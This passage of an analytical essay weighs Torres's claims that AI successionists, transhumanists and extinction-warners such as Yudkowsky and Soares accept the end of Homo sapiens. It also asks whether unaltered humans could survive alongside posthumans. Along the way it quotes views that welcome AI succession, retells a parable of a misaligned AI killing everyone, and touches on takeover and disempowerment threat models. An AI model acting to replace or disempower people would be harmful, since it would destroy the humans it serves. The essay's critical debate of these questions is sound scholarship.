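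Other supporters of e/acc deny that they want to replace anyone. The investor Garry Tan wrote that more technology means more humans as well as more AIs, and an issue of the movement's newsletter lists human flourishing among its core values. Torres suspects that these statements are marketing, and Truthdig quotes another issue, according to which e/acc "isn't human-centric". The simpler explanation may be that members of this loose online movement disagree. Verdon's answer is clear enough to count as accepting replacement, provided the successors are conscious.

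### Replacement as inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable", that AIs might "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2025.

This conclusion doesn't follow from inevitability alone. Everyone's death is inevitable too, and doctors still try to delay it. Even if AI were certain to succeed us one day, resistance might delay that by centuries, or make the transition peaceful instead of a massacre. Sutton also needs the premise that the succession would not destroy what matters most.

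In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton says that biological extinction is "not the point" because our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". He mainly holds that replacement is inevitable, but he also thinks it is acceptable because of what would survive. When Jacobin asked Bengio to respond to Page and Sutton, Bengio called what they want "playing dice with humanity's future" and said it should be a crime.

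Sutton also compares AIs to children. He asked The Wall Street Journal's interviewer whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The interviewer then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he doesn't think "there's anything sacred about human DNA", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

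The economist Robin Hanson similarly compares AIs with our biological descendants and questions why people fear the AIs more. Human values have changed greatly over the centuries, and Hanson expects our biological descendants to become strange to us too, and to take control of the world from us as every generation does. AIs that learn from human culture would also inherit much from us, so he sees little reason to favour the descendants who share our DNA. He treats some form of succession as inevitable and succession by AI as acceptable.

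The comparison with children is helpful for thinking about control, since parents accept that their children will one day run things without asking them, but it doesn't help with killing. Children normally outlive their parents without killing them, and a parent who objects to being murdered by a child isn't prejudiced against the young. In Benatar's terms, the comparison might justify a dying-extinction, but Sutton's interviewer had asked about a killing-extinction.

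Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, makes the milder claim that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" in the long run. He takes comfort in being a small part of a universe that is moving towards greater complexity. Someone could agree with him about the next million years and still be horrified by the idea of humans being replaced this century.

### How many people think this?

Nobody seems to have counted the people who say this openly. Torres wrote in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) that the idea of separate AIs replacing humanity had become "wildly popular within Silicon Valley". In the same article, Torres quotes Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people. But Lanier also told The Wall Street Journal that the number who believe this "is small", though they hold influential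 positions.

Samuel reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, though attendance doesn't prove agreement. A researcher at a major AI company told her it was okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. That is one person's view. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued at the symposium that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

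### Peter Thiel's hesitation

Critics often place the investor Peter Thiel in this group because of a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. Douthat remarked that some people in AI hope for a successor species, or for a merger of mind and machine, then asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said "I don't know", and added that there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat asked again, "Should the human race survive?", and Thiel said yes.

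He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their "whole body". Later in the interview he said he would rather keep his body than have a computer program simulate him.

In *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (2026), Novak leaves out Thiel's "yes" and writes that his stammering "said it all". Torres quotes the whole exchange and concludes more carefully that Thiel doesn't appear to endorse replacement by separate AIs.

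Thiel may have hesitated partly because of how the question was worded. His view implies that the human race should not "endure" if that means staying roughly as it is, but he can say yes if it means that people like him go on living in greatly altered bodies. His remark about implicit questions fits this explanation, though he may also have had real doubts. He then described a transformation, which would be a terminal extinction in Torres's sense if it changed everybody so much that no *Homo sapiens* remained, even if nobody had died.

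### Musk's "biological bootloader"

In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts, Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

Musk used the "biological bootloader" phrase again in October 2026. President Trump had ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", and Musk had just adopted the term, according to *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026). When another user pointed out that he was already calling it that in 2014, Musk replied that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

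*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions to Elon Musk's remarks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought he was claiming that we are building a successor species. Novak concluded that Musk has "no allegiance to humanity as a species". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more restrained. It reported that Musk had recast his old warning while still raising concerns about safety.

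Musk's tone changed between 2014, when he hoped that humans were not just a bootloader, and 2026, when he described how a bootloader could succeed. But he didn't say in the 2026 post what happens to humans afterwards. A computer normally keeps its bootloader after starting up, though the bootloader no longer controls anything. Taken literally, the metaphor suggests that humans would lose control, not that they would die.

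Two later interviews support that reading. According to another translation on 虎嗅网, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson on 20 October that humans could not feasibly stay in charge of machines a million times more intelligent. He expected superintelligence to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, mostly watching from a distance. He wanted developers to make it curious, so that it would find human civilisation worth keeping.

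Musk came closest to clarifying his view on 1 December, in Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded*. The host asked whether it would be a tragedy or a law of nature if humans were only a bootloader. Musk replied that digital intelligence would eventually exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, but that humans should not let themselves be replaced for that reason. He said humans should remain as a last safeguard, because we don't yet know how robust machines are and humans have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth. His favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish.

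凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) points out that Musk's argument about robustness is based on engineering rather than sentiment. It would no longer hold if machines proved tougher than humans. But his liking for the Culture novels and what he says he told Page don't depend on that argument. On this evidence, Musk thinks the end of human control is inevitable and can accept that, but he doesn't welcome the end of humans.

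Torres had earlier argued that Musk isn't worried about our being replaced, only about what might replace us. Torres's main evidence was Neuralink, Musk's company for connecting brains to computers, which Torres sees as a step towards a world run by posthumans. The December interview is evidence that Musk does worry about our being replaced. It leaves some doubt about whom he would call human, because he also said that a person with entirely rewritten DNA would still be human if they behaved like anyone else in everyday life, which many posthumans wouldn't.

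### The argument over "AI successionism"

In 2026 several writers began calling people who want AI to inherit the world "AI successionists." Samuel defines them as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir" and that we should hand the world over to it, even if that means our extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström also wrote about "successionism."

Torres accepts that such people exist but dislikes the label "successionism". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), they argue that it will lead readers to think successionism is the only form of "pro-extinctionism" in Silicon Valley. Many people there reject being displaced by separate AIs but want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks these people also favour the end of *Homo sapiens* and disagree with successionists only about who should come next.

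Torres cites Altman as an example, who has said that we need to merge with machines to survive superintelligence. Altman also signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading. Torres also cites Amodei, who has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he adds that they carry risks.

Samuel's article is less open to this complaint than Torres suggests. She reports that some guests at the symposium were transhumanists, who hope to keep "some version of humanity going", and that not everyone there called themselves a successionist. A biologist told her that humans should merge with AI and then let it control its own evolution and ours, and that only a select group would make it through. His view supports Torres, because a change that transforms the select group could replace everyone else, and the term "AI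 successionism" doesn't convey that.

"Pro-extinctionism" has the opposite fault, because it covers too much. Torres separates two steps, creating or becoming a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. In Torres's terms, people who want both hold the "replacement view", and people who want only the first hold the "coexistence view". Altman's and Amodei's remarks concern the first step. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, and relies on a prediction that posthumans would have no reason to keep us. Even if the prediction is right, wanting something that would lead to extinction may be reckless, but it is different from wanting extinction, much as a person who drives too fast doesn't want a crash.

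## Would those who warn of extinction accept the end of Homo sapiens?

Torres makes this charge most fully against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose warnings are among the most literal. Torres wrote in Truthdig in October 2025 that they "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct", and that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the future they want. If Torres is right, even people who warn that everyone will die aren't trying to save *Homo sapiens*.

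Torres doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity".
2. They hope for a future full of posthumans, and want humanity to build a controllable superintelligence that would bring it about.
3. *Homo sapiens* would almost certainly die out in that future.
4. So when they warn of extinction, they mean only that our species might die out without leaving worthy successors.
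5. Most readers think they mean the end of our species, and the book doesn't correct them, so it misleads its readers.

Whether our species would die out in such a future depends on how posthumans would treat people who remained human. The rest of the argument is about what Yudkowsky and Soares believe and tell their readers, so we can check it against their own words.

Some of Torres's evidence comes from what Yudkowsky and Soares have written. They say in their book that "humanity should not go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which leaves room for a replacement that isn't bleak. Torres also quotes a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now leads. In a footnote, MIRI writes that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do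 so safely. The most startling evidence, though, comes from three conversations.

### What Yudkowsky said, and when

In November 2024 Yudkowsky discussed AI with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. "It's not that I'm concerned about being replaced by a better organism", Torres quotes him as telling Wolfram. "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." The contents list for the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), shows a segment on "species succession" about twenty minutes in, followed by one on consciousness and the preservation of value. If the remark comes from that part of the conversation, Yudkowsky was explaining what worries him about AI taking our place.

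This supports Torres fairly well. Yudkowsky could have said that both things worried him, and he named only one. But he didn't say whether the better organism would replace us because we were killed or because our children were different.

Two months later Yudkowsky spoke to Faggella, the organiser of the "worthy successor" symposiums. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, published the interview on 24 January 2025 in a series on how to govern advanced AI. The interview's title, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, suggests that they mainly discussed making people smarter as a less dangerous route than building AI. The interview is probably the source of a statement Torres calls "jaw-dropping". Yudkowsky said he "would ultimately make that trade-off" if the sacrifice of everyone alive were "the only way, and a reliable way" to bring "godlike things" into existence. By godlike things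 he meant superintelligences that care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun. He added that this isn't "the trade-off we are faced with".

Torres includes that denial, but then says that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade if he did face it. Yudkowsky's word was "ultimately", which suggests that he would make the trade despite finding the loss terrible. Later in the article, Torres drops the conditions and writes that Yudkowsky would sacrifice all of humanity to bring about this utopia.

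Yudkowsky made the older remark, about clearing people off the Earth, in early 2023, in a follow-up session to his appearance on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. According to *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, the host Ryan Sean Adams wanted to end on some hope, so he asked Yudkowsky to imagine that humanity was still alive in 100 years and living in "coexistence" with a superintelligence, and to explain how that had happened.

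Yudkowsky thought "coexistence" was the wrong word. He predicted that people would have solved alignment, and that if humans were alive at all, the superintelligences would be "quite nice to them". He questioned whether it would be ethical to have human children if people could have transhuman ones instead. He compared having human children in that case to deliberately having "a very crippled child", a comparison Torres finds deeply offensive. He did see a case for letting existing people have eternal youth and refuse brain upgrades.

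In his happy future, "beings of light having lots of fun" would live inside computers powered by the Sun. He said there might be "enough real sentiment in people" to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park.

Torres quotes most of this answer, including the part about refusing upgrades, but cuts some of it. Yudkowsky said he had friends who "disagree with me so much about this point". He also said that this future had always been the goal for everyone who had long worked on the problem, then corrected himself, saying "Maybe not literally everyone", but "the whole old crew". Torres leaves out the correction and tells readers that everyone in the AI safety camp has always been fighting for this.

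Yudkowsky's words about clearing humans off the Earth probably meant that people would move out, though they sound like a plan for extermination when Torres repeats them without the rest of the conversation. Adams had asked about a future in which humanity survives, and Yudkowsky had just predicted that superintelligences would treat humans well. The sentiment he had in mind was apparently affection for the Earth, since he also suggested maintaining the Sun so that the park would last. He didn't say what would happen to someone who refused to leave.

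### The authors' reply

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their position in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*. They are answering people who think it might be best if a smarter species replaced us, which is nearly the opposite of Torres's complaint, and they don't mention Torres there. They quote one of these people, Sutton, as asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all.

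They reply that it matters both whether people alive now are killed and what happens afterwards. They say wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They like the idea of one day building minds that surpass ours, but say that killing everyone who gets in the way of your vision "sounds like supervillain behavior".

They also expect the killing to achieve nothing of value. A superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with a story in which engineers reassure each other that their AI won't have simple goals. The AI then burns every human for fuel, destroys the civilisations around other stars, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, because no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI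 never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart.

The authors call their values "cosmopolitan", meaning they care about minds of all kinds, including those that run on transistors and want things we don't. They argue that these values are a reason to oppose most possible superintelligences, because an AI that lacked them would leave no room for anyone else's values.

They hope that "humans (or our descendants)" will live alongside new and alien civilisations. They think it would be dystopian for civilisation to keep the values of 21st-century humans forever, just as it would have been for morality to freeze thousands of years ago. They also say, "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday."

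*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, discusses people alive today more directly. Some people argue that lives will be lost if superintelligence is delayed, because it could cure cancer and the diseases of ageing. The piece answers that a superintelligence would kill "exactly the same people". It argues that people who are sick today have a better chance if humanity backs off and continues with gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrower kinds of AI.

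Torres could respond that this is just what a general reader wants to hear. But the people around Yudkowsky have long been concerned about death. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay about the ways AI could go wrong, describes LessWrong, the forum he founded, as driven by the "age-old quest to defeat death". People with that aim would be unlikely to accept everyone being killed.

### Whom do they count as humanity?

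Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares use "humanity" to include posthuman descendants, but doesn't quote either of them defining it that way. Bostrom and MacAskill do define it broadly, and Torres may be assuming that Yudkowsky and Soares do too.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "human" and "humanity" in more than one sense. On Bankless, Yudkowsky contrasted "human children" with "transhuman children", and said "the humans" for people in something like their present form. On the website If Anyone Builds It, machines that think and feel are "humanity's children", and so separate from humanity. In the passage about a grotesque tragedy, "humanity" means people who could be killed. But Yudkowsky and Soares also long for humanity to grow up and explore new worlds, "transforming itself in the process", which suggests that people could change a great deal and still be humanity. So Torres is probably right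 about enhanced people and uploads, but not about an AI that simply takes our place.

There is much less doubt that they hope for a posthuman future. Yudkowsky described the one he hopes for to Adams, and both authors say on the website that they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. *Varieties of Doom* lists missing out on the transhumanist future as one kind of doom.

Torres exaggerates their hurry, though, by writing that they want to build superintelligence "as quickly as possible". On the website, they reject building it "as soon as possible" and favor taking the time to "massively improve our understanding first", and they want to back off "for the foreseeable future".

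### What the trade-off implies

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares hope for posthumans, their warnings could be about more than dying out without worthy successors. The warnings would be limited to that only if Yudkowsky and Soares also gave no weight to the deaths themselves. The statement to Faggella is the best evidence that Yudkowsky gives the deaths too little weight, but it doesn't show that he gives them none.

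Let D be how bad it would be to kill everyone alive, and let G be how good a wonderful posthuman future would be, measured on the same scale. Someone who would sacrifice everyone when there was no other way to get that future believes that

G > D.

If G is the value of a future and D is the badness of killing everyone to reach it, someone who didn't care about the killing at all would believe that D = 0. Anyone who puts D above zero should choose a peaceful route to the same future if there is one, because that outcome is worth G rather than G − D.

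In practice neither route is certain. Suppose, to keep things simple, that rushing to build superintelligence would kill everyone and still have a probability p of leading to the wonderful future, while waiting would kill no one and have a probability q. Waiting is better if

qG > pG − D.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that q is much larger than p. If they are right, waiting is better however much the deaths count, which is why they can say that there is no "fundamental tension" between protecting people now and caring about the long-term future. It also means that we can't tell from their policy how much they care about the deaths, because someone who set D at zero would campaign for the same halt. We have to rely on what they say.

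The two concerns would conflict if rushing gave the better chance of a good future. Rushing would then be the better choice whenever p − q exceeded D/G. If someone thought the posthuman future was a million times as good as the deaths were bad, improving the chance of that future by slightly more than one in a million would be enough to justify killing everyone. Yudkowsky's conditions are far stricter, because a sacrifice that is "the only way, and a reliable way" has p close to 1 and q equal to 0. But he was describing a case in which he would make the trade, and didn't say how small p − q could be before he would refuse.

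His statement is hard to reconcile with the line about supervillains. If it is always villainous to kill everyone for the sake of your ideals, it is villainous in Faggella's example too. Perhaps Yudkowsky thinks no real person could know that such a plan was reliable. Soares may disagree with him about the hypothetical case. Torres attributes the same outlook to both Yudkowsky and Soares, but Yudkowsky made all three remarks.

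The bioethicist Murilo Vilaça has complained about a similar use of a hypothetical case. He and a co-author had argued that if human extinction were imminent and unavoidable, it would be better to create silicon-based successors that preserved some of what is valuable about humans than to do nothing. Torres cited their paper in a footnote, objecting to the sort of "digital eugenics" it explores, which is Torres's term for replacing our species with supposedly superior digital beings. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) replied that he and his co-author had never advocated extinction, or replacement by superior beings.

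Vilaça is right that planning for a disaster isn't the same as wanting one, but his defence helps Yudkowsky less. In Vilaça's example humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, and the only choice is what to leave behind, whereas in Yudkowsky's people die because somebody decides to sacrifice them. Yudkowsky says he would accept that trade, though many people would refuse it however wonderful the successors were.

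### Changing without killing

The other two remarks don't require killing anyone. If every parent chose to have transhuman children and every adult eventually chose to be upgraded, *Homo sapiens* would disappear, and Torres would call this a terminal extinction. Yudkowsky seems to look forward to something like this. But he would let existing people refuse the upgrades, and if some of those who refused stayed young forever, *Homo sapiens* might never die out.

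| Future | What the authors have said about it | Is *Homo sapiens* gone? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with something worthless | Both call this a tragedy and expect something like it if companies rush ahead | Yes |
| Someone sacrifices everyone to create wonderful successors | Yudkowsky would accept it if it were reliable and the only way, and denies that we face this choice | Yes |
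| People freely choose upgrades and transhuman children | Yudkowsky hopes for something like this | Yes, if everyone chooses them |
| Some people choose eternal youth without upgrades | Yudkowsky sees the case for letting them | No |
| Civilisation keeps today's human values forever | Both call this dystopian | No |

Torres thinks the differences between these futures matter less than their common result. Torres writes in Truthdig that "the outcome is the same either way": our species dies out whether or not we can control the superintelligence we build.

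But in a peer-reviewed article published the same year, Torres sides with the "equivalence theorists", who hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. On this view, humanity dying out would not be bad if it happened because people freely chose to stay childless, but killing eight billion people would be about as bad as anything could be. By that standard, an AI massacre is very different from a free choice to become posthuman, even though no *Homo sapiens* remain after either.

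Torres can still object that the choice wouldn't be free, or that posthumans would kill anyone who refused. These worries are serious, but they are about coercion and killing, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they oppose killing too.

The same article makes it hard to believe that Yudkowsky and Soares don't mind the deaths. It describes a "consensus view" that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres thinks nearly everyone accepts this, including most people who want humanity to go extinct. Torres would need strong evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares are exceptions, and their published reply is evidence against it.

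### Does the charge apply to everyone who warns?

A few months before the article on Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres argued more broadly in Truthdig that when TESCREALists talk about human extinction, they mean final extinction. According to Torres, they value our survival only until we have produced our successors, and after that our species is "as disposable as a placenta".

Torres grants that not all TESCREALists openly want our species to end. Some are "extinction neutralists", who don't care whether it survives once posthumans have arrived. Torres mentions the transhumanist Ben Goertzel, who suggests that some "legacy humans" could live on into the posthuman era. Torres places nearly all TESCREALists between indifference to our species' survival and wanting it to disappear.

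Another of Torres's examples is Ord, who wrote that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres admits that Ord never says our species should then die out. Ord was writing about people changing, and he didn't say there whether he would mind if some people stayed as they are. To call him indifferent, Torres also has to predict that posthumans wouldn't keep us around.

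Vilaça accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of some members of a group is true of the whole group. He objects that Torres's academic article represents transhumanists with just two texts by Bostrom. The objection is weaker against the Truthdig articles, which quote more people, but a few quotations still can't support a claim about "nearly all" of a large and loosely defined group. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative at all.

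Torres has also accepted that transhumanists used to talk differently. The writer R. U. Sirius edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010. In an interview with Torres titled *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius recalled that people in that world mostly discussed longer lives and other enhancements. Sirius said the idea of sacrificing nearly everybody for imaginary future people hadn't seemed to be circulating. Torres replied, "That sounds right to me."

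Many people who warn of extinction have shown no interest in a posthuman future. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, notes that the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. It also quotes Hinton's warning that AI could "wipe out humanity", which people can object to whatever they think about uploads. Bengio has condemned the future Page and Sutton want.

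Some people who warn of extinction reject posthuman aims outright. Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement and has argued against genetic enhancement. Andrea Miotti seems to want humans to stay in charge. A month before talking to Yudkowsky, Faggella published a podcast interview with Miotti called "A Human-First AI Future".

Torres is the clearest example. Torres is sceptical of AI "doomers" and doesn't think anyone is close to building a superintelligence. But in the article attacking Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres agrees with them that a superintelligence we couldn't control would probably kill everyone on Earth. Torres also doubts that we could ever control one. A superintelligence would keep rewriting its own code, so its makers would need a guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last. Torres quotes Yampolskiy, who compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine.

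Torres therefore wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, as does the campaign group Stop AI, and wants people to value our species "as an end in itself". That phrase is hard to reconcile with the equivalence view, which holds that the absence of our species is not bad in itself. But Torres's position clearly shows that a person can fear extinction by AI without hoping for posthumans.

### Does the book mislead its readers?

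The authors use the word "dies" in the book's title literally, to mean that people will be killed. Torres has a better case about the word "if". The authors believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions, but they hope that someone will eventually build it safely. Torres contrasts this with the book's sentence "Humanity could still decide not to build it". Someone who wanted only a long delay could also write that sentence, but a reader who knew nothing else about the authors might well conclude that they wanted a permanent ban.

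Torres goes further and accuses them of carefully hiding "dark secrets". That accusation is hard to maintain because Torres's evidence comes from a published report and from podcasts that anyone can listen to. The authors also state their long-term aim on the book's website. They explain there that the subject didn't seem important to their core argument, but that they thought it was worth addressing "somewhere, even if not in the main body of the book".

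They are right that the core argument, that a superintelligence built soon would kill everyone, doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky hopes will happen later. Similarly, an engineer's warning that a planned chemical plant will explode and kill the whole town is no less true if the engineer would like to see a safer plant on the same site in fifty years.

But townspeople who never want a plant there would still want to know the engineer's plans before joining the campaign. Similarly, someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue may support a halt without realising that the authors want the halt to end one day, or that Yudkowsky's ideal future might contain very few people like the reader. The authors could have said so in a paragraph of the book. Its website answers a question about nonhuman values, but most people who buy a bestseller will never look that up.

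Torres can therefore still fault the book for not telling readers that its authors hope for a posthuman future, or that one of them would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* if what followed was good enough. But Torres hasn't shown that the authors are indifferent to the deaths they warn about, or that other people who warn of extinction share Yudkowsky's hopes.

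## Would humans survive alongside posthumans if AI went as planned?

AI companies warn that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. Torres (2026) writes in *The Media Is Failing Us* that if a superintelligence is instead aligned with the TESCREAL worldview, "our biological species will almost certainly die out".

*AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) defines an "aligned" AI by the future it leads to, whereas most researchers define it by what the AI's makers intended. Torres reasons that alignment means preventing existential catastrophes, and that an existential catastrophe is any failure to reach a posthuman utopia, so an aligned AI must be one that brings the utopia about. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI can avoid causing a catastrophe without building a utopia.

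On the usual definition, an obedient AI would end the species only if its makers asked for that or for something that led to it. Torres mostly fears the second case. Torres calls the coexistence view, in which people create or become posthumans without replacing humanity, "totally implausible" and expects the posthumans to replace us regardless of what anyone wanted.

### What Altman and Amodei have said

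In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post that is his fullest statement on the subject, Altman predicts that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine links will all happen unless we destroy ourselves first. He expects conflict between two species that both want to dominate the planet, so he thinks a merge of humans and machines is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he writes, we might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a phrase Musk also uses, and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch".

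Altman's preference for merging with machines depends on his prediction that these technologies will arrive. A person can prefer merging with machines to fighting them and still wish that nobody had built them. Altman has sounded keener elsewhere. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes him telling The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love the "full-on-crazy version," in which we upload our brains to the cloud.

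Altman uses the term "the merge" so loosely that it is hard to tell what it would do to *Homo sapiens*. He says it could mean electrodes in our brains, or all of us becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Unlike universal uploading, friendship with a chatbot would not end the species.

Torres predicts that the elites will merge with AI and leave everyone else behind, and claims that Altman's own "best-case scenario" is for the rest of us to be enslaved and eliminated. This misreports Altman's post, which describes the best case as "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". But Altman doesn't say what would happen to someone who refused to join, and Torres is right to ask who would own the computers that uploads run on and whether poor people could merge at all.

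Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* also claims that Altman's "good case" for AI would result in human extinction. In May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". He rejects replacement by separate AIs, but people could be augmented so much that they would no longer be *Homo sapiens*.

Amodei has written about modified biology and uploads mainly as things that could go wrong. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he supposes that humanity has dealt with the more obvious dangers of AI and then has to cope with very fast scientific progress. He thinks people might become able to raise their intelligence or radically change their biology. He hopes this will turn out well, but worries that people who make themselves smarter might also become unstable or hungry for power. He writes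 that uploads "might someday" help humanity but also carry "risks I find disquieting".

Torres states this much more firmly than Amodei does. In one article, Torres describes the risks as ones "we'll need to overcome, because transcendence is the ultimate end-goal", which Amodei doesn't say. In another, Torres says Amodei wrote that superintelligence will let us upload our minds within three to eight years, though Amodei's own words were "might someday".

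Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is better evidence of what he wants. In it he supports "biological freedom", meaning that everyone should be able to choose what to become. *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) calls this a less weird-sounding name for "morphological freedom", the transhumanist idea of a right to transform oneself. That seems fair, and Amodei is endorsing this freedom as well as predicting it. But a right to choose what to become includes the right to stay as you are, so on this evidence Amodei holds the coexistence view.

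In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) also complains that people discuss the future of AI in an excessively "sci-fi" tone, and gives uploaded minds as an example. He objects to how such talk sounds to others, which doesn't show that he opposes uploading.

In these statements, neither man says that people who remain human should disappear. To show that their plans would still end the species, Torres has to show that coexistence wouldn't last.

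### Why Torres thinks coexistence would fail

Torres argues that in a world run by posthumans, ordinary humans would have nothing to contribute to science, the economy or politics, but would still use finite resources that posthumans could put to what they considered better purposes. Humans would become "not just useless, but impediments", and Torres doesn't expect them to last for "more than a brief moment". Torres adds that some posthumans might think they had an ethical reason to get rid of humans, and quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways".

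The argument assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. People don't always behave like that. They look after relatives who will never work again, and they pay to protect animals that do nothing for them. But people have driven many species extinct without disliking them, often by taking the land they lived on.

The further posthumans had spread, the smaller the share of their resources they would need to give up for humans to survive. Greenblatt estimates that even a hostile superintelligence might need less than a billionth of its resources to spare the Earth, so slight goodwill could be enough once a civilisation had settled other stars. The share would be far larger in the early decades, when humans and posthumans all still lived on Earth and wanted the same land and energy.

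Time also works against coexistence, because the protection of humans has to hold every year. Suppose that it has a 0.1% chance of failing completely in any given year. The chance that it lasts a thousand years is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37,

and the chance that it lasts ten thousand years is less than one in 20,000. The yearly risk needn't stay the same, of course. It might fall as posthumans and humans got used to each other, or as humans settled in more places. Humanity would also run some risk of extinction every year if there were no posthumans, so someone comparing the two futures should compare both risks.

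### What could protect people who stayed human?

Laws could forbid posthumans from harming humans or taking what humans need to live, but some powerful group of posthumans or AIs would have to want to enforce them, because humans couldn't enforce laws against beings far more capable than themselves. "AI 2040", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes one such arrangement. As Torres describes it, people willingly hand all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" superintelligences. Torres understands the plan to be that these AIs would transform only people who wanted it.

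A guardian like that could protect people who refused. But it would have to stay virtuous, because people who had given it all their power couldn't take it back. Torres also doubts that people would hand over power as willingly as the scenario assumes, since nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence to run the world. Scott Alexander, who helped with the plan, thinks that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

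Property might protect people for a while, even if posthumans weren't kind. Humans own all the land and companies today, and could live on rents and dividends after they stopped working. For this to last, posthumans would have to respect existing property rights, and the owners would have to avoid selling or losing what they own. The English landed aristocracy is a discouraging precedent, because it began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so the precedent doesn't directly support Torres's claim, which is about survival.

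Posthumans who used to be human might protect us because they would remember being like us and still have human friends and parents. This is the main advantage of transforming people over building separate AIs, but it requires affection for humans to survive both the change and the arrival of later generations who had never been human. Competition could also weaken that affection. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of uploads in which most minds are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Those people might happen to care about ordinary humans, but competition wouldn't have selected them for that.

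Finally, everyone could have a right to refuse enhancement, but that right is of little use if the people who exercise it can't earn a living or follow the decisions that affect them. Torres reports Kurzweil as saying that if you don't upgrade yourself, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that it is hard to imagine how humans could keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", and welcomes a version of the merge for that reason. If that is right, people who refused to merge would lose their influence and need one of the other protections.

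### Losing power without an enemy

Torres asks why posthumans would decide to keep us. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that doesn't require such a decision, posthumans, or an AI that wants power.

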